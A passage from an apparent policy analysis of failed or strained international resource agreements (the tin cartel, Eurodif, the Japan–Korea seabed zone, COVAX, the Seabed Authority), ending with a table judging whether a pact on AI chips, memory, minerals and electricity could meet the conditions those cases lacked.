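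Banks and brokers proposed a new company that would take over the Council's debts and sell the tin over three years. Governments would have put in £200 million. Most members conditionally supported the final plan, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it on 6 March 1986. Indonesia, whose share would have been £15 million, said it would not gain enough to justify the cost.

The creditors then sued the member states. English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so its members did not owe its debts. In December 1989 the members agreed to pay about 40% of what the creditors claimed, without admitting liability. Banks aware of this case would probably want written guarantees from governments before lending to a jointly owned chip or mineral reserve.

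The Council's main weakness as a cartel was that outsiders could replace the supply its members held back. Prest (1986) similarly concludes in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that such agreements need realistic prices and control of a high share of production. Mallory instead mainly blames the members' failure to agree on whether they wanted a stable price for everyone or a high price for producers. He also thinks the Council might have survived if exchange rates had moved differently.

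These explanations are compatible. The high floor encouraged Brazil to expand, and the members' disagreement kept them from lowering it. Better exchange rates would have given the Council more time, but its members would still have been losing market share.

The producers' next attempt partly supports this view. In March 1987 their own association introduced export quotas, and Brazil and China cooperated without joining. Mallory credits the quotas with clearing most of the surplus tin by mid-1989. But Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, finds that later sales from Brazil and China did much to make the association's efforts ineffective.

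### Iran's share in a French enrichment plant

In 1973 Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain became partners in Eurodif, a company that would enrich uranium in France. France would run the plant, and the others would help pay for it and buy the enriched uranium without seeing the technology. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, only French law governed the plant, whereas Urenco operates under a treaty between its three governments.

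In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment. According to a report described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a French-Iranian company called Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif and Iran held 40% of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif.

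Iran's entitlement to a tenth of Eurodif's output would have been valuable to a country with many reactors. Eurodif could provide about 8 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year. A large reactor needs roughly 120,000 a year, so Iran's share could have supplied six or seven.

Iran's revolution came in 1979, the year the plant started operating. The new government initially did not want nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif and Sofidif sued in France for damages and tried to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan, according to the summary of *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982). In 1984 France's highest court ruled that Iran's immunity as a state did not automatically protect this money, because it came from the same commercial deal as the claim.

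By 1991 Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. Its foreign minister travelled to France that July to sign a settlement, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* relays French newspaper reports that the talks failed when Iran asked for enriched uranium. The newspapers noted that Iran had no working nuclear power station. At the end of the year the two countries agreed a settlement that included no uranium. France repaid the loan with interest, a total of $1.6 billion, and French companies received compensation for the cancelled contracts.

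Iran kept its shares but never received any fuel from the plant. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on its dividends.

The two governments explain this differently. France said the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iranian officials allege that France withheld the uranium under American pressure, according to The Washington Institute, and they cite Eurodif as a reason for Iran to enrich its own. Iran's case is weakened because Iran abandoned the contract first and did not ask for the fuel while the contract was still running normally. Nobody knows whether France would have delivered if Iran had kept paying throughout the 1980s.

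Still, once Iran wanted the fuel, it could not force the host country to deliver it. Its shares gave it a claim on profits, but its claim to uranium depended on a separate contract that could end while it still held the shares. Partners in a chip plant could reduce this risk by making their supply contracts last as long as their shares and by arbitrating disputes outside the host country. Even then, an arbitrator could award them money but could not make the host's customs officers release the chips.

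### The Japan–Korea joint development zone

Japan and South Korea both claim part of the seabed in the East China Sea. In January 1974 they agreed to look for oil and gas there together and leave the boundary unsettled. Army Recognition puts the joint zone at 82,557 square kilometres, more than eleven times the size of the Malaysia–Thailand gas area. The treaty took effect on 22 June 1978 and was to last at least fifty years.

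Under the *Agreement Between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* (1974), each government authorises its own companies. A Japanese and a South Korean company then sign a contract for part of the zone, choose one of them as operator, and share the costs and output equally. If one government authorises no company, the other country's company has no partner and cannot drill. The Malaysia–Thailand area is less exposed to this problem because its Joint Authority signs the contracts itself.

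When the two countries negotiated, international law seemed to favour South Korea. In 1969 the International Court of Justice had described a country's continental shelf as the natural extension of its land territory under the sea. On that basis, South Korea claimed the seabed almost as far as the Okinawa Trough, a deep basin close to Japan's southern islands. The JoongAng Ilbo's *Continental Shelf Agreement Emerges as a New Variable in Korea-Japan Relations* describes the treaty as a compromise reached after Japan strongly objected.

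The law then changed in Japan's favour. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives every coastal state a shelf out to 200 nautical miles, whatever the geology, unless that shelf overlaps with another state's. In 1985 the International Court ruled in a dispute between Libya and Malta that geology did not matter within that distance. A line halfway between the Japanese and South Korean coasts would now give Japan most of the zone.

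Companies drilled seven wells in the 1980s and found nothing worth producing. Japan has not officially designated an operator for further exploration since 1993, according to The Korea Times (2024). In September 2024 the joint committee met for the first time in almost four decades, but a South Korean official warned that the meeting would not automatically lead to more exploration.

Since 22 June 2025, either government has been able to end the treaty by giving three years' notice. The Korea Times (2025) described the two countries as at a crossroads when this became possible, but did not report that either had given notice. Some newspapers say the treaty expires in June 2028, but under its text it stays in force after its first fifty years until one side ends it. Notice given in December 2026 would end the treaty in December 2029.

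The usual explanation in South Korea, that Japan expects a larger share once the treaty ends, can be only part of the reason. Suppose an oil field would be worth 100 units today, Japan would get half under the treaty and 90% without it, and each year of delay reduces the field's value by 5%. Japan would then gain by waiting only if the treaty ended within about eleven years. In 1985 the treaty still had 43 years to run, and after that long Japan's 90% would be worth only 10 units, compared with the 50 it could have at once.

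Waiting makes more sense if nobody would have produced any oil in the meantime. This is close to Japan's own account, since Army Recognition reports that Japan doubted whether the zone's resources were worth developing. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the treaty failed because Japan had little to lose by waiting and might get a better boundary later.

Japan also has a reason not to end the treaty. China claims much of the same seabed, and without the treaty the two countries might have to negotiate with China as well as with each other.

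### COVAX

WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX in April 2020 so that countries could buy Covid-19 vaccines together. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. COVAX would order from several manufacturers in case some vaccines failed. It would divide doses mainly by population until each participant had enough for 20% of its people.

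These rules did not stop participants from also buying directly. By May 2020 the United States, which did not join COVAX until 2021, had arranged to buy up to 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the UK and the EU soon signed large contracts of their own. Manufacturers therefore owed many of their early doses to governments that had ordered before COVAX had much money. COVAX also depended heavily on one factory. The Serum Institute of India was to supply it with 200 million doses in the first half of 2021, according to Science Chronicle (2021).

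COVAX began deliveries to poorer countries in late February 2021. At the end of March, as infections rose, India restricted exports and cut COVAX off from the Serum Institute's doses. Devex's *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule* reported that COVAX had by then delivered 54 million doses to 121 countries. India's foreign ministry denied that India had banned exports and said that vaccines were primarily for use at home. Science Chronicle contrasts this statement with a May order that stopped the institute from sending five million doses to the UK. Indian exports to COVAX resumed only in November.

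COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered about 910 million, roughly a tenth of all the doses given worldwide that year. About 543 million of COVAX's doses were donations, mostly from rich countries that had bought more than they needed. COVAX bought only about 367 million itself, or 18% of its target. Donors chose when to give their doses, and 310 million arrived in December alone, according to Inter Press Service.

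India's restrictions are the best-known cause of the shortfall, but the 200 million doses due from the Serum Institute by mid-2021 would have filled less than a fifth of the gap at the end of the year. The restrictions' full effect was larger, because the institute would have supplied more doses in the second half. In a statement quoted by AFP (2021), COVAX also blamed manufacturers' deals with individual countries, slow increases in production and late applications for regulatory approval.

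The Bureau of Investigative Journalism put more of the blame on COVAX. It found that COVAX had failed to assert control over its supplies, which left it exposed to export bans and richer buyers, according to Dental Tribune's *COVAX fails to deliver*. COVAX could have spread its orders more widely, but it is unclear how much more it could have bought, because it had too little money to outbid governments in 2020 and few vaccines had approval in early 2021.

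COVAX failed to meet its 2021 target because large buyers had already signed their own contracts with manufacturers. It also could not enforce delivery when India, where its main supplier was based, restricted exports. If it had ordered more from suppliers elsewhere, it might have coped with the Indian restrictions. COVAX recovered once the shortage eased, but most of the people who needed doses in mid-2021 had to wait. Gavi counts nearly 1.9 billion doses delivered to 146 economies by the end of 2022. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths* cites a model that supports the figure in its title.

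### The International Seabed Authority

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep Pacific seabed. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the "common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica manages the minerals there for about 170 members and has broader authority than any other shared body that governs a resource.

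A company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. In the original design, it also had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and give the applicant the other. An applicant that made one half worse therefore risked receiving it.

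President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 because his government objected to its limits on seabed production and to rules that would have made companies share their technology. In 1994 the other countries dropped both and guaranteed a seat on the International Seabed Authority's council to the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. President Clinton signed the revised terms, but the Senate never approved them, so the seat is still empty.

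The United States also had its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national waters. Congress intended it as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect for the United States. NOAA issued exploration licences in the 1980s, but nobody went on to mine commercially.

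The Authority's members have struggled to agree on rules for mining. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules. The Authority missed the deadline in July 2023. In March 2025 the company announced that it would apply for a permit under the American law instead. Trump ordered officials on 24 April to speed up such permits, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific.

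The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could license mining in the area unilaterally. That July its council asked for an investigation into whether companies with contracts had broken their obligations, but did not finish the mining rules. In January 2026 NOAA introduced a faster procedure that lets companies apply for exploration and mining together. The Metals Company applied under it the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area to about 65,000 square kilometres.

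The Authority cannot block an American permit, but its members could make one less useful. The convention forbids them to recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside its rules. The Metals Company relies on the Swiss-based offshore firm Allseas for its ships and equipment, and has tested processing with a Japanese smelter. Switzerland and Japan are members, so their governments could restrict this work. Doing so would cost their own companies money and might provoke Washington.

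The United States, a major power with its own licensing system, stayed outside the Authority, so a company under contract with the Authority could turn to it when progress was slow. American officials say that the United States never accepted the Authority's rules and that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. The Metals Company blames the Authority for missing its deadline. About 40 states see the delay as sensible and want a moratorium or pause because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed. Earlier rules might have kept the company in the system, but they would not have bound the next American applicant.

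### Five conditions applied to AI's inputs

The table shows whether four inputs meet the conditions that were not met in these cases. The answers are for a case in which the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands try to reach an agreement and China stays out, as it has with Pax Silica. They are judgements based on the situation at the end of 2026, and those marked "uncertain" could easily change.

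Chips and memory best meet the first condition, which the Tin Council could not meet. Including China would improve the result most for minerals, but would give it the same power over deliveries that France had over Iran's uranium. The Ruhr Authority avoided that problem only because the Allies occupied the territory where the coal was.

| Condition | Leading-edge chips | High-bandwidth memory | Refined minerals | Electricity |
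|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot replace the supply | Yes, for now: TSMC makes about 90%, and China has no commercial EUV machines | Yes, but uncertain: three companies make all of it, while China's CXMT is growing in ordinary memory | No: China is the outsider and refines most of the rare earths and gallium | No: every state generates power, and developers can install gas turbines |
| Delivery is enforceable against the host | No: each government can refuse an export licence, and no common court could overrule it | No: South Korea and the United States keep their own export controls | No: China can restore its export bans by announcement | No: a grid operator under the host's law can cut off a data centre in seconds |
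| No partner expects better terms by waiting | No, but uncertain: the United States may need Taiwan less once more plants open in America | Uncertain: sellers profit from the shortage now but would have less bargaining power after it ends | No: importers expect new refineries to strengthen their position within three to ten years | Yes, but uncertain: a host with spare power may lose its advantage as other countries build more |
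| Large buyers have not contracted outside | No: OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have made very large chip deals | No: buyers have already reserved more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Uncertain: many contracts are private, and Japan and South Korea already hold national stocks | No: Microsoft, for example, agreed in 2024 to buy a reactor's output for 20 years |
| No major power stands apart | No: China is outside, and the United States rejects centralised control | No, but uncertain how much it matters: China does not yet have a share of this market | No: China, the main holder, accepts no outside say over its exports | No: China accounts for about a quarter of the electricity that data centres use |
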